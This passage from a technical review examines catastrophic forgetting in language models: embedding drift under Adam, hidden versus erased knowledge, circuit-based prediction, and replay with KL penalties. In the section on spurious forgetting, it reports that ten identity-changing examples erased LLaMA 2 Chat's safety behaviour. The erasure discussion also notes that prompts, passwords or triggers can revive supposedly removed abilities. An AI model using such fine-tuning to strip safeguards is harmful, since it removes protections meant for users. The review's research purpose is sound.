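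Typical gradients in Han and colleagues' experiments were about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for output embeddings and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the body. If gradients of these sizes were constant, Adam would take steps of 0.83η and almost exactly η, where η is the learning rate, so a 400-fold difference in the gradient would become a 1.2-fold difference in the step. Gradients that keep changing sign cancel out in Adam's running average, m, and produce much less movement. Adam therefore amplifies the weak but consistent gradients that absent tokens receive.

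This makes the analysis by Masip and colleagues less reassuring, because they assumed plain gradient descent. Their calculation is about the feature vectors and Han's is about the readers, but in both cases an improbable answer produces a small gradient. With Adam, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small change. The problem may be less severe with optimisers that don't rescale each weight separately, such as Muon, which Han and colleagues did not test.

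The embeddings moved much as this explanation predicts. In three of the models trained on Korean, a single shared direction accounted for 66–81% of the movement in the embeddings of absent tokens, compared with only 3–13% for common tokens.

In the geometric account, this would be misreading, because the readers move even if the features don't. Undoing the shared movement after training should then restore much of the old performance. But when Han and colleagues did this, forgetting stayed at 98–110% of its previous level and the models became worse at Korean. When they instead kept the shared movement and removed the rest, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, so the rest had apparently been compensating for the shared movement. Freezing experiments can therefore identify a change that leads to forgetting, but the damage may not stay in the weights where it began.

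Weight decay, which Masip and colleagues identify as a threat to unused features, did not cause the forgetting here. Switching it off made little difference in Qwen, and in Pythia 410M the change in forgetting was within the normal variation between runs.

### When familiar words are not the problem

The pattern changes when the new data resemble the old. Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers. Freezing the output embeddings prevented at most 3% of forgetting in the two Pythia models and 12% in Qwen, which uses the same weights for its input and output embeddings. Freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28–45% of forgetting but also reduced learning by 4–15%, so in this setting some of the weights that cause forgetting are also needed for learning.

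With KoAlpaca, whose instructions are in Korean, the output embeddings became important again. Slowing the drift of the affected embeddings prevented 30–43% of forgetting. But freezing all the output embeddings in the Pythia models prevented none, possibly because it also blocked the compensating changes. Freezing attention prevented 43% of forgetting in Pythia 410M and 30% in Pythia 1.4B, with almost no effect on learning. Han and colleagues do not establish what role attention plays.

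When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small biography model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Missing vocabulary is an unlikely cause of this forgetting. The model forgot more when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

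The collapse depended on the people being new to the model. A model that had already seen some people less often than others did not show the same rapid loss when the team trained it further on the less common ones. Its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Since the model's attention patterns barely changed, Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the loss happens in the feed-forward layers. In the key-value description of such a layer, the same key can respond to more than one name. For example, a key might respond with a strength of 2 to a new name and 1.5 to an old one. If training on the new person changes the key's value vector by Δ, the layer's output changes by 2Δ for the new name and 1.5Δ for the old one. The old person's city then gets mixed up with the new person's.

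To test whether feed-forward layers alone could cause the collapse, the team trained a small network without attention to link 8,192 artificial names to attributes, then gave it new pairs to learn. It showed the same early collapse. This shows that attention isn't necessary for the effect, but the evidence that feed-forward layers cause it in the language model itself is indirect. It relies on ruling out other parts of the model and on the similarity to the small network. Attention, for example, wasn't fully ruled out, because the team checked which tokens the heads attended to but not whether the information they carry had changed. Freezing the feed-forward layers during fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

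### How much of the disagreement comes from data and measures?

Vocabulary explains much of the difference between the two main results. The new biographies came from the same generator as the old ones, so the tokens for cities, employers and degrees remained common during fine-tuning. Han and colleagues' rule therefore implies that little of the forgetting should come from output embeddings. Their comparison of English and Korean instructions supports this, although only Pythia 410M used the same learning rate for both languages.

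The same reasoning may apply to *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which also fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people. Han and colleagues associate that paper with freezing the lowest layers to reduce forgetting. When they tried this on Qwen with Korean text, forgetting rose by 2.5% and the model learned 11% less. Freezing these layers could easily fail when the vocabulary changes, even if it works for new biographies.

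The studies also measure loss on different tokens. Han and colleagues average it over every token in English text and code, so a general fall in the probability of English words has a large effect on their results. Zucchet and colleagues measure it only on the tokens that express facts about people. A model could lose many of those facts with little change in its average loss on English.

Another approach describes forgetting by its effect on the model's predictions, without assigning it to a component. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) derive how training on a new task changes predictions on an old one. The change depends on how similar the two tasks' gradients are. They find that forgetting is concentrated in a few patterns of change across the old predictions. The result is exact if only a linear output layer is trained, and approximate for full fine-tuning.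 It is compatible with forgetting in either the output embeddings or the feed-forward layers, since changes in either could produce such patterns.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026), the largest survey, adds little to this dispute because its results are unreliable. It covers 20 models and places the damage in early attention heads and middle feed-forward layers, but it reports scores for closed models such as GPT-5.5 High after several rounds of training without explaining how anyone trained them.

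A better comparison would train one model on two sets of new biographies, one using familiar cities and employers and the other using names made of different tokens. Researchers could then freeze the output embeddings and the feed-forward layers in turn, and measure both factual recall and average loss. If vocabulary determines where the model changes, freezing the output embeddings should have a much larger effect for the second set.

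The answer also affects how to interpret the experiments on fictional concepts. Yao and colleagues calculate the forgetting degree after training on biographies, which rarely contain words such as "cave" or "dive". The softmax loss could lower the logits of all such words, even if the model's representation of the dorvin hardly changes. Measuring how much the logit for "cave" also falls after unrelated prompts would show how much of the forgetting degree is specific to the concept.

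## Is forgotten knowledge erased or only hidden?

A model that no longer completes "A dorvin lives in a" with "cave" may have lost the link between "dorvin" and "cave", or it may still store the link but now score other answers higher. Hidden knowledge might return with a better prompt or a little retraining, but a model has to relearn erased knowledge from text that contains it. The difference matters when someone wants a model to forget something, such as private data, because hidden knowledge can resurface.

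Psychologists in the 1960s already distinguished what a person has stored in memory from what they can recall, and in the 1980s researchers found that retraining a neural network on some forgotten associations could restore others. For language models, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) showed that a different prompt can bring back abilities that seemed lost after fine-tuning. This is direct evidence that the model still had those abilities, because changing the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. As *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, retraining a model or editing its weights produces a new model, so recovering knowledge by those methods needs more careful interpretation.

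### Restoring old facts by training on others

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* used a form of retraining that does not reteach the answers. The researchers trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it on questions about people from this group. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

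At each checkpoint, the researchers trained a copy of the model on half of the old questions for one epoch and tested it on the other half. The halves had no facts in common, so a copy could pass only if it still stored the answers. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and even those from the end of training scored 96%. This test was also stricter than the direct test, since it required the whole answer and the direct test checked only the first token.

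The researchers call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model kept its knowledge but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. They found a similar pattern in safety training. Ten examples that changed the model's identity cut the safety score of LLaMA 2 7B Chat from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original training was still stored, because a model might learn a general habit of refusing from ten examples even if none of its earlier safety training had survived. Training on other people's birth dates, by contrast, can't teach the model a birth date it doesn't store.

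### Collapse, recovery and erosion

"Task alignment" describes what the model lost but doesn't explain what hid the facts. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for this, based on a case where old facts return without any retraining on old material.

They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, into two random halves. They first trained a small transformer on sets A and B together until it recalled every fact, then on biographies of new people from either B′ or C.

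| Set | People | Answers come from | Stage of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2,000 | First half of each list | Initial |
| B | 2,000 | Second half | Initial |
| B′ | 500 new | Second half | Further |
| C | 500 new | Both halves | Further |

The second stage used the same kind of text as the first, so this experiment is closer to continual pre-training than one that uses questions and answers.

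Training on C slowly and steadily reduced recall of both old sets. Training on B′ left recall of B mostly intact at first, but recall of A collapsed before the model had learned most of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined. In a transformer with the usual feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% and ended at 75%. In an attention-only version, it fell to 12%.

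Even at the lowest point, both models still had most of the information. When limited to answers from A's half of the list, the standard transformer ranked the right one first for 97% of the facts, and the attention-only version did so for 86%. Answers from the other half were outranking the old answers, whose order relative to each other had barely changed.

### Why the old facts disappear together

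To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a minimal model with two weight matrices and a normalisation step between them. The input for each fact is a key, a vector that stands for its subject:

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

Here μ is a component that all subjects share, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the subjects share. In the biographies, the shared part comes from the wording around the name, such as "The hometown of … is". The first matrix turns the key into a hidden state, hᵢ = W₁kᵢ.

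Suppose the model takes a training step of size η on a new fact b. Its first matrix changes by −η times the product of the error δ_b and the key k_b, where δ_b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. The hidden state of an old fact a therefore changes too:

change in hₐ = −η (k_b · kₐ) δ_b

The specific parts of two keys are almost at right angles in a space with many dimensions, so the overlap k_b · kₐ is close to α. Averaging over all the new facts gives

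change in hₐ ≈ −ηα δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction. This is the common shift.

The shift is harmful only if it favours the wrong answers. Before the second stage, the model spreads its predictions for unfamiliar people over both halves of the list. The answers in B′ all lie in one half, so every new fact pushes probability towards that half. With C, the new facts push probability towards both halves, and the effects largely cancel.

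In an invented example of how a shift in logits hides a fact, Boston is the correct birthplace of someone in A, and the shift adds 6 to the logit of every city in the second half.

| City | Half of the list | Logit before | Logit after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston (correct) | First | 10 | 10 |
| Chicago | First | 6 | 6 |
| Denver | Second | 5 | 11 |

The model now answers "Denver", although it still prefers Boston to Chicago by the same margin.

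The shift also forms much faster than the model can learn individual facts. A new fact's own error reaches its hidden state with a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of new facts, while the part shared by all the errors reaches every hidden state with a weight of α. The minimal model had 128 new facts and α = 0.5, so the shared part had 64 times the weight.

### Why the shift reverses

Normalisation rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so the part that identifies the individual fact shrinks if the common shift grows. For example, if the fact-specific part of a hidden state has length 1, adding a shift of length 2 at right angles to it makes the total length √5. Normalisation then reduces the fact-specific part to 45% of its former length.

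At first, this helps the model with the new facts. Their fact-specific parts still point to wrong answers, and shrinking them makes the model less confident in its mistakes. Once the model has learned the individual answers, the same shrinking weakens correct predictions, so training starts to undo the shift. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for its length s:

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σm_shared − s·m_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

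Here d is the number of dimensions and σ is the length of the fact-specific part. The margin m_shared measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and m_own measures the same for the fact-specific parts.

The shift grows when the expression in brackets is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Suppose σ = 1, s = 2 and m_shared = 0.1. If m_own is −0.5, the bracket is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. When m_own rises to 0.5, the bracket becomes 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The margin m_shared falls to nearly zero early in training, because the shared direction can move predictions into the correct half of the list but not to the correct answer within it.

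The old facts then become readable again because their own parts have changed little. In the minimal model, removing normalisation made the collapse permanent. Drawing the new answers from the whole vocabulary left only gradual forgetting.

The timing in the transformers also supports this account. In the attention-only version, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but it always came when the model recalled 36–44% of the new facts. This threshold isn't universal, since with 125 new people instead of 500, the lowest point came at 89% recall. The learning rate did affect the depth of the collapse, which the equation doesn't explain.

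**Erosion comes instead from variation in the overlap between keys.** This overlap is only approximately α, and the small remainder differs for each pair of facts, so each new fact also moves each old one slightly in its own way. Normalisation doesn't reverse these movements, and they accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors. In the minimal model, wrong answers to old questions matched the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact. A correction common to all the old facts can't repair these confusions between individual facts.

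The second matrix, which turns hidden states into logits, also keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. When the researchers froze it, old facts recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

### Two ways to undo the shift

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should restore the old facts. Palit and colleagues first tested this on the transformer's logits. For each attribute, they averaged each logit's change over all the facts in A, then subtracted these averages from the logits for each fact. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow erosion. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

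The average contains no information about which answer belongs to which person, so subtracting it can't put facts back. However, the subtraction requires a list of old facts with the same form, and nobody has such a list for everything a large model has learned.

The second intervention changes the weights instead. When the minimal model trains on new facts, their common contribution to the change in its first matrix is a single outer product of the average error and the shared key. A matrix of this kind has rank one, meaning that it reads only one direction of its input and writes along only one direction of its output. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. The researchers took the change in each weight matrix since the start of the second stage and subtracted its largest piece:

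W_edited = W_new − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

Here u₁ and v₁ are the output and input directions of the piece, and σ₁ (unrelated to the σ above) is its size.

This edit requires the original weights, and undoing the whole update would trivially restore every old fact, so the size of the edit matters. In the pretrained model that the researchers tested next, the removed piece made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. As a control, they removed a random rank-one matrix of the same size, which had no effect on recall.

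### Does this happen in a pretrained model?

The pretrained model was OLMo 2 1B. The team tested it on 422 facts from CounterFact, a collection of statements about such things as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship. In separate runs, the model trained on one of two kinds of new facts, whose answers never began with the same token as an old answer:

- Invented people with random employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. A person's name gives no clue to the answers.
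- Real products and their manufacturers, limited to facts the model didn't know. The kind of product gives a clue, since a car probably comes from a carmaker.

Recall of the old facts first rose from 87% to about 93%, although the model was training only on new ones. For every old fact it newly got right, the model had already ranked the correct answer first among the possible answers, but below a continuation that was not one of those answers. The new documents taught it to give an answer at that point in the sentence. Some of the old knowledge was therefore already hidden before the second stage began.

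The two runs then diverged. In the run with invented people, recall of the old facts fell sharply, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then gradually declined again. In the run with real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. The table shows recall with and without the largest piece of the update.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, piece removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, piece removed |
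| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

After 400 training steps on real products, recall had fallen 32 percentage points from its original level, and the edit restored 24 of those points. Most of this forgetting was therefore reversible, even though further training had not reversed it.

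The edit also removed some new knowledge, so it might merely have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, the researchers compared the edited model with a checkpoint of the unedited model that recalled the same share of new facts. When both recalled 66% of the new facts about products, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the unedited one 72%. When both recalled 34%, the difference was larger (88% versus 73%).

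Palit and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two runs to what the model can infer from the subjects. For invented people, the shared direction can only help the model reach the right group of answers, but for products it can also help the model choose within that group, so there is no training pressure to remove it.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pretrained model. The two kinds of facts also differ in other ways, such as the number of relations and whether the names are real. Recovery after a collapse also doesn't necessarily leave a model better off. At step 400, the model trained on invented people recalled fewer old facts than the one trained on products, although only the first had shown any recovery.

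### What to expect from a real domain

Facts in a real domain resemble the products more than the invented people. In medicine, for example, the ending of a drug's name often indicates its class, and the class suggests what the drug treats. A model can use these patterns to learn new facts faster. If the explanation above is right, the same patterns would also keep the common shift in place, and old facts would stay hidden no matter how long training lasted.

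But a medical corpus also contains many kinds of sentences, with answers spread across the vocabulary. Their effects might partly cancel, as they did with set C, and slow erosion would then account for more of the forgetting. Palit and colleagues expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data, but they think the collapse may be more general.

The common shift doesn't fully explain the earlier findings either. In both the original study of spurious forgetting and the study where Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their biography model on new people, the new people's attributes came from the same lists as the old people's. Both setups resemble set C, which should produce a slow decline, yet both studies saw a rapid collapse. The format of the text, the number of new people or the learning rate might explain the difference. Something other than a shift towards a separate group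 of answers must also be able to hide old facts.

Palit and colleagues' findings also appear to conflict with the Korean experiments of Han and colleagues, in which undoing the shared movement of output embeddings didn't restore performance on English. Palit and colleagues edited only the attention and feed-forward weights, not the embeddings. A shift in the hidden states may be easier to undo after training than one in the output embeddings, but nobody has compared the two edits on the same model.

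### Features that outlast the outputs

Image classifiers provide further evidence that outputs can fail while the features behind them survive. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, measured two kinds of forgetting after each new task:

shallow forgetting = change in the network's own accuracy on an old task

deep forgetting = change in the accuracy of a linear probe on the same task

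The researchers train a new probe on the network's final features after each task. If the probe can still classify old examples that the network gets wrong, the features still separate the old classes, but the output layer's decision boundary is no longer in the right place.

Across three image datasets, deep forgetting was usually smaller than shallow forgetting, and it was negligible in pretrained networks. Replaying a few old images was enough to keep the classes separable, but the output layer needed far more of them.

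Without replay, the surviving features are fragile. According to the team's theory, what remains of an old class moves into directions that the current task doesn't use. Training on that task no longer changes it, but weight decay multiplies it by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With the values the team used for one of its networks (η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001), the average signal would fall to 37% of its original strength after 100,000 steps.

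Separability is also a weaker standard than knowledge of a fact. A pretrained network may separate two kinds of birds without having trained on their names. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that, without replay, forgotten classes behave like classes the network never learned. A probe's success is therefore evidence of retained learning only if the same probe does worse on a comparable network that never trained on the task. Arbitrary facts make a cleaner test, because a probe can't recover an unfamiliar person's birthplace unless the language model stores it.

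*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* tracked both outputs and representations long enough to see the second kind of loss. Besides the bilingual experiment, the researchers trained a model with 12.6 million parameters on an artificial language in which every symbol has several equivalent spellings. They then continued training on text that used only half the spellings. The model soon stopped producing the others but could still interpret them in a prompt. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more steps.

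The two changes also depended on the learning rate in different ways. If updates keep pushing a weight in one direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate. Random updates partly cancel, so the distance is about η√t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a steady change happen in a third of the time and a random drift reach the same distance in a ninth of the time. The old spellings disappeared from the model's output as expected for a steady change, while their representations decayed as expected for random drift.

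This slow drift differs from the erosion that Palit and colleagues describe, which comes from learning new facts and fades as the model masters them. Noise continues even when nothing is left to learn. But the evidence from natural language is limited. The bilingual model had only about 34 million parameters, and when the researchers fine-tuned larger code models on particular formatting styles, they saw a similar separation only in some cases.

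### What would count as erasure?

Studies define erasure differently. The formal definition in *Spurious Forgetting* counts knowledge as retained if training on data with no overlapping facts can bring the loss on the old task back to its original level. This definition has no category for partial forgetting, such as when the edit to OLMo restored most but not all of the old facts. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower test that allows no change to the weights. An ability counts as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even though light fine-tuning may bring some of it back.

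A stricter standard is more useful for deciding what the weights still store. A fact is erased if no intervention that leaves out the fact itself makes the model do better on it than on a similar fact it never learned. Nobody can try every intervention, so a study can prove that a fact was hidden but can only provide evidence that it was erased. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) similarly concludes that a low score on direct questions implies neither deletion nor intact storage.

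| Test | What a success shows | Why a failure doesn't prove erasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different prompt | The same weights still store the fact | Another prompt might work |
| Retraining on other old facts | The fact survived, if the two sets are independent | Retraining may be too short or cause new damage |
| Removing a common shift | The shift was hiding the fact | Something else may be hiding it |
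| A linear probe | The hidden states contain the information | The model may encode it in a non-linear way |
| Fast relearning of the same fact | Some trace probably remains | Strong suppression also slows relearning |

The artificial language shows that a failed prompt is weak evidence that knowledge has been erased. When the researchers gave the model text containing the dropped spellings, it used that text correctly to predict what came next but still didn't produce those spellings.

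Relearning speed should be compared with how fast a model that never had the knowledge learns it. Before its representations decayed, the bilingual model recovered its missing language almost immediately, but afterwards recovery was much slower. In the artificial language, though, relearning began to slow while a probe could still read the old spellings almost perfectly, because the model first had to undo a growing preference against them. For the simplest patterns, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, even when the representations were intact.

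A stronger version of this test leaves the target out of the retraining data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) ran this test on a small model after trying to erase a concept. The concept became detectable again for two of the erasure methods.

Accuracy, loss and the forgetting degree can't show whether knowledge is hidden or erased, because either would lower the score of the correct answer. Comparing question formats gives a first clue. After Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on biographies, it failed almost all open questions about older facts, and its multiple-choice score also fell by more than half. If training had only made the model more likely to answer any question with a city or employer, the ranking of four older answers should have changed little. The large fall therefore suggests damage to individual facts, unless the training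 also made the model worse at multiple-choice questions in general. Retraining the model on half of the older facts and testing it on the other half would help distinguish these two explanations.

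## Can forgetting be predicted and prevented?

Developers want to predict what a model is likely to forget and protect that knowledge without slowing new learning. They can base predictions on the circuits for individual concepts or on the new text alone. Ways to reduce forgetting include replay (mixing old data, or text the model generates itself, into the new training data), limiting how far the weights can move, and changing one optimiser setting. Most studies judge these methods by average loss or general benchmarks, which can hold steady while a model loses particular concepts.

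### What circuits predict

Yao and colleagues compared the shape of each concept's circuit with its forgetting degree, the drop in the correct answer's logit after further training on biographies. The table gives the rank correlations across 500 concepts.

| Circuit measure | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 3.2 1B | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
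| Mean k-core | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Unevenness of eigenvector centrality | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Global efficiency | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In GPT-2 Large, these measures had almost the same correlations with learning degree (0.41 to 0.45). Random graphs with the same number of edges showed almost no correlation, so the size of a circuit probably doesn't explain the result. The average importance score of a circuit's edges had a weaker correlation (0.28) than the measures of its shape.

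Yao and colleagues suggest that circuits with a few dominant hubs learn strongly but are easier to disrupt. Results from the two LLaMA models give this idea little support, though the team notes that centrality hardly varies between concepts in those models, which would weaken any correlation. As with learning, even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. That might help in choosing which of several thousand concepts to protect, but it is too weak to predict reliably whether any single concept will be forgotten.

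These correlations are predictions only if the team extracted the circuits before the biography training, and the paper doesn't specify when it did so for the main results. In two other experiments, the team used circuits from before the forgetting stage. One followed 862 concepts from AntiLeak (the collection of recent real-world facts) for which GPT-2 Large had answered multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers ranked the concepts by how uneven centrality was in their circuits and split them into five groups. After the biography training, the model had lost 67.6% of its correct answers in the first group, and this share fell steadily across the groups to 50.9% in the last.

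This is a real prediction, but the paper leaves unclear whether the first group had the most centralised circuits, which would support the idea about hubs, or the least centralised ones, which would contradict it.

### Are strongly learned concepts more fragile?

Yao and colleagues also found that concepts with a high learning degree tend to have a high forgetting degree, which they describe as a trade-off between how strongly a model learns a concept and how well it retains it. However, the arithmetic of the two definitions could produce this correlation by itself. This objection doesn't come from a published reanalysis, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

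Both degrees contain the logit at the end of concept training. Here are three invented concepts that start and end at the same level:

| Concept | Start | Peak | End | Learning degree | Forgetting degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 18 | 4 | 16 | 14 |

The two degrees are perfectly correlated, but the model does no worse on concept C than on concept A, because its final logit is the same for both.

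The problem doesn't depend on such neat numbers. If the three logits are statistically independent of one another, the expected correlation is

σ₁² / √((σ₀² + σ₁²)(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the start, peak and end logits across concepts. With equal standard deviations, this gives 0.5. If the peaks vary twice as much as the other two, it gives 0.8.

Statisticians have known about this kind of effect for a long time. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts how Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that two ratios with a common denominator have a correlation of about 0.5 even when all three quantities are random. Stroke researchers met a similar problem when they compared patients' first scores with their later improvement. *Recovery after stroke* gives the general formula for a correlation between a score and a change that includes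 it. Applied to forgetting, it becomes

correlation of peak and forgetting degree = (σ₁ − rσ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where r is the correlation between the peak and end logits. Suppose the peaks vary three times as much as the ends. The result is then 0.97 for r = −0.5, 0.95 for r = 0 and 0.94 for r = 0.5. A researcher who found a correlation of about 0.95 could hardly tell whether strongly learned concepts end up lower than the others, higher, or no different.

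A correlation between measures that share a term can still reflect something real, and *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* defends the stroke finding on those grounds. But such a correlation needs a further check, which Yao and colleagues don't provide. They examined the fifth of concepts with the highest learning degrees, whose peak logits averaged 21.27 and whose forgetting degrees averaged 20.95. The average logit after the biographies was therefore only 0.32, so the average forgetting degree nearly equaled the average peak. The team argues that the correlation must reflect how the model encodes concepts, since the peaks ranged from 18 to 24. But a wide range of peaks strengthens the correlation that the shared term produces.

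The forgetting degrees in this group ranged even more widely, from 14 to 26, so the end logits must have differed by at least 6. A better test would check whether, among concepts with the same starting logit, those with higher peaks end up lower. The team repeated the analysis with log-probabilities, but this leaves the shared term in place.

The circuit correlations have the same weakness. If dense circuits tend to occur with high peak logits, density will correlate with the degrees of both learning and forgetting, even if it is unrelated to what the model retains. That would explain the nearly equal correlations for learning and forgetting in GPT-2 Large. The multiple-choice result avoids this problem because it is a count of lost answers, not a difference between logits.

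### Counting tokens before training

Han and colleagues predict forgetting with much less computation, without circuit analysis or training. They use vocabulary deficiency, the share of the old text made up of tokens that are rare in the new text. This measure correctly ranked mathematics, code and Korean by the amount of forgetting in Qwen and the two Pythia models, and it also ranked four earlier comparisons correctly.

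The share did not reliably predict how much a model forgot. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, it was 50.6% for mathematics and 52.5% for code, yet the average loss on old text rose seven times as much after training on code as after training on mathematics. Across ten combinations of model and data, the rank correlation was only 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 that the team had set in advance. Using the models' initial loss on the new text to correct for differences between them also failed.

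Learning rates also complicate the ranking. Han and colleagues used the best rate for each domain, and in Qwen both this rate and forgetting increased from mathematics to code to Korean. The comparison of mathematics with code in the two Pythia models avoids this problem because all four runs used the same learning rate. It supports the ranking but covers only two domains.

### Replaying the concepts most at risk

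If circuit density identifies vulnerable concepts, a developer who can replay only some of the old text could choose the text for those concepts. Yao and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 Large. They trained the model on AntiLeak, extracted a circuit for each of the 7,140 concepts in AntiLeak, and ranked the concepts by circuit density. They then trained the model on biographies while replaying the AntiLeak text for the top-ranked concepts. For comparison, they also tried choosing concepts at random or by the size of their gradients. The table shows how often the model still ranked the correct AntiLeak answer first.

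| Concepts replayed | Random choice | Largest gradients | Densest circuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 11.76% | 15.17% | 22.49% |
| 5% | 40.39% | 41.96% | 51.58% |
| 10% | 60.94% | 59.57% | 69.15% |
| 50% | 82.48% | 81.90% | 86.48% |

Without replay, accuracy was 1.93%. The circuit method did best at every budget, and its advantage over random choice was smallest when the model replayed half of the concepts.

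In the first row, the model replayed only one per cent of the concepts, or about 71, so even perfect recall of all of them would add only about one percentage point. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from concepts that the model did not replay. This fits the evidence from Palit and colleagues that some forgotten facts are only hidden. The concepts with the densest circuits may therefore be the best reminders for the rest, rather than the most vulnerable. Separate scores for replayed and unreplayed concepts would help to settle this.

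The experiment also omits an obvious comparison, ranking concepts by their peak logit. Yao and colleagues say the gradient method does poorly because it picks poorly learned facts, which leave little to protect. If so, choosing the best-learned facts might work as well as choosing the densest circuits, and would require only one ordinary run of the model per test sentence.

Extracting the circuits took 83.4 minutes on one GPU, or about 0.7 seconds per concept, compared with 11.1 minutes for the gradients. The extraction happens only once and is easy to divide among several GPUs. For a real corpus, compiling a list of concepts with test sentences would probably be more work.

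Unlike most remedies, circuit-aware replay has been shown to preserve recall of specific facts. But the evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and the paper does not report how well the model learned the biographies, so the method's effect on new learning is unknown.

Replay can limit how much a model learns from new data, because old examples take up space in the training set that new ones could use. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuning study, 59 of 256 training examples were replay. One method of generating the replay examples lowered average forgetting to 2.0%, from 3.0% with random replay, but halved the gain on the new task, from 0.98 to 0.49 percentage points. Another method kept the full gain, with average forgetting of 2.3%.

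### Replay without the old data

Developers often have no access to a model's original training data. A language model can generate a substitute, since text sampled from it resembles the text it learned from. *Forgetting in Language Models* uses such samples in an extra term of the training loss:

total loss = loss on new text + λ · penalty on replayed text

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can be the usual next-token loss, or it can be the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original:

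KL = Σ p_old(t) · ln(p_old(t) / p_new(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t. Suppose the original model completes a sentence about dorvins with "cave" (probability 0.8) or "forest" (0.2), and after some training the model gives each word 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It would be zero if the predictions had not changed.

The next-token loss and the KL penalty push the weights in the same direction on average when the original model generated the text. But the next-token loss treats the sampled word as the only right answer, so it pushes towards "cave" in 80% of samples and towards "forest" in the others. The KL penalty uses both probabilities every time, which makes training less noisy.

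The researchers tested this by training a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general web text and then, for several epochs, on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. They call the second stage fine-tuning, but it is continual pre-training in the usual sense. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the old text was real or generated by the model, and the next-token loss led to only slightly more.

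They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta hasn't released Llama's training data, so they replayed either text sampled from the model or text from OLMo 3's training data. With the KL penalty, both kinds of replay almost eliminated the drop in accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Training on the OLMo 3 text with the next-token loss instead caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because Llama had to learn another unfamiliar kind of text.

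The method seems to extend to larger models. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Replaying text that only approximated the original data reduced forgetting by a factor of about three without impairing new learning. Adding a KL penalty gave the best results.

The effect of a KL penalty depends on which text it is applied to. Han and colleagues applied one to the new Korean text. This prevented about 96% of forgetting in Qwen but also 95–98% of the learning, because it penalized the model for changing its predictions on the text it was supposed to learn.

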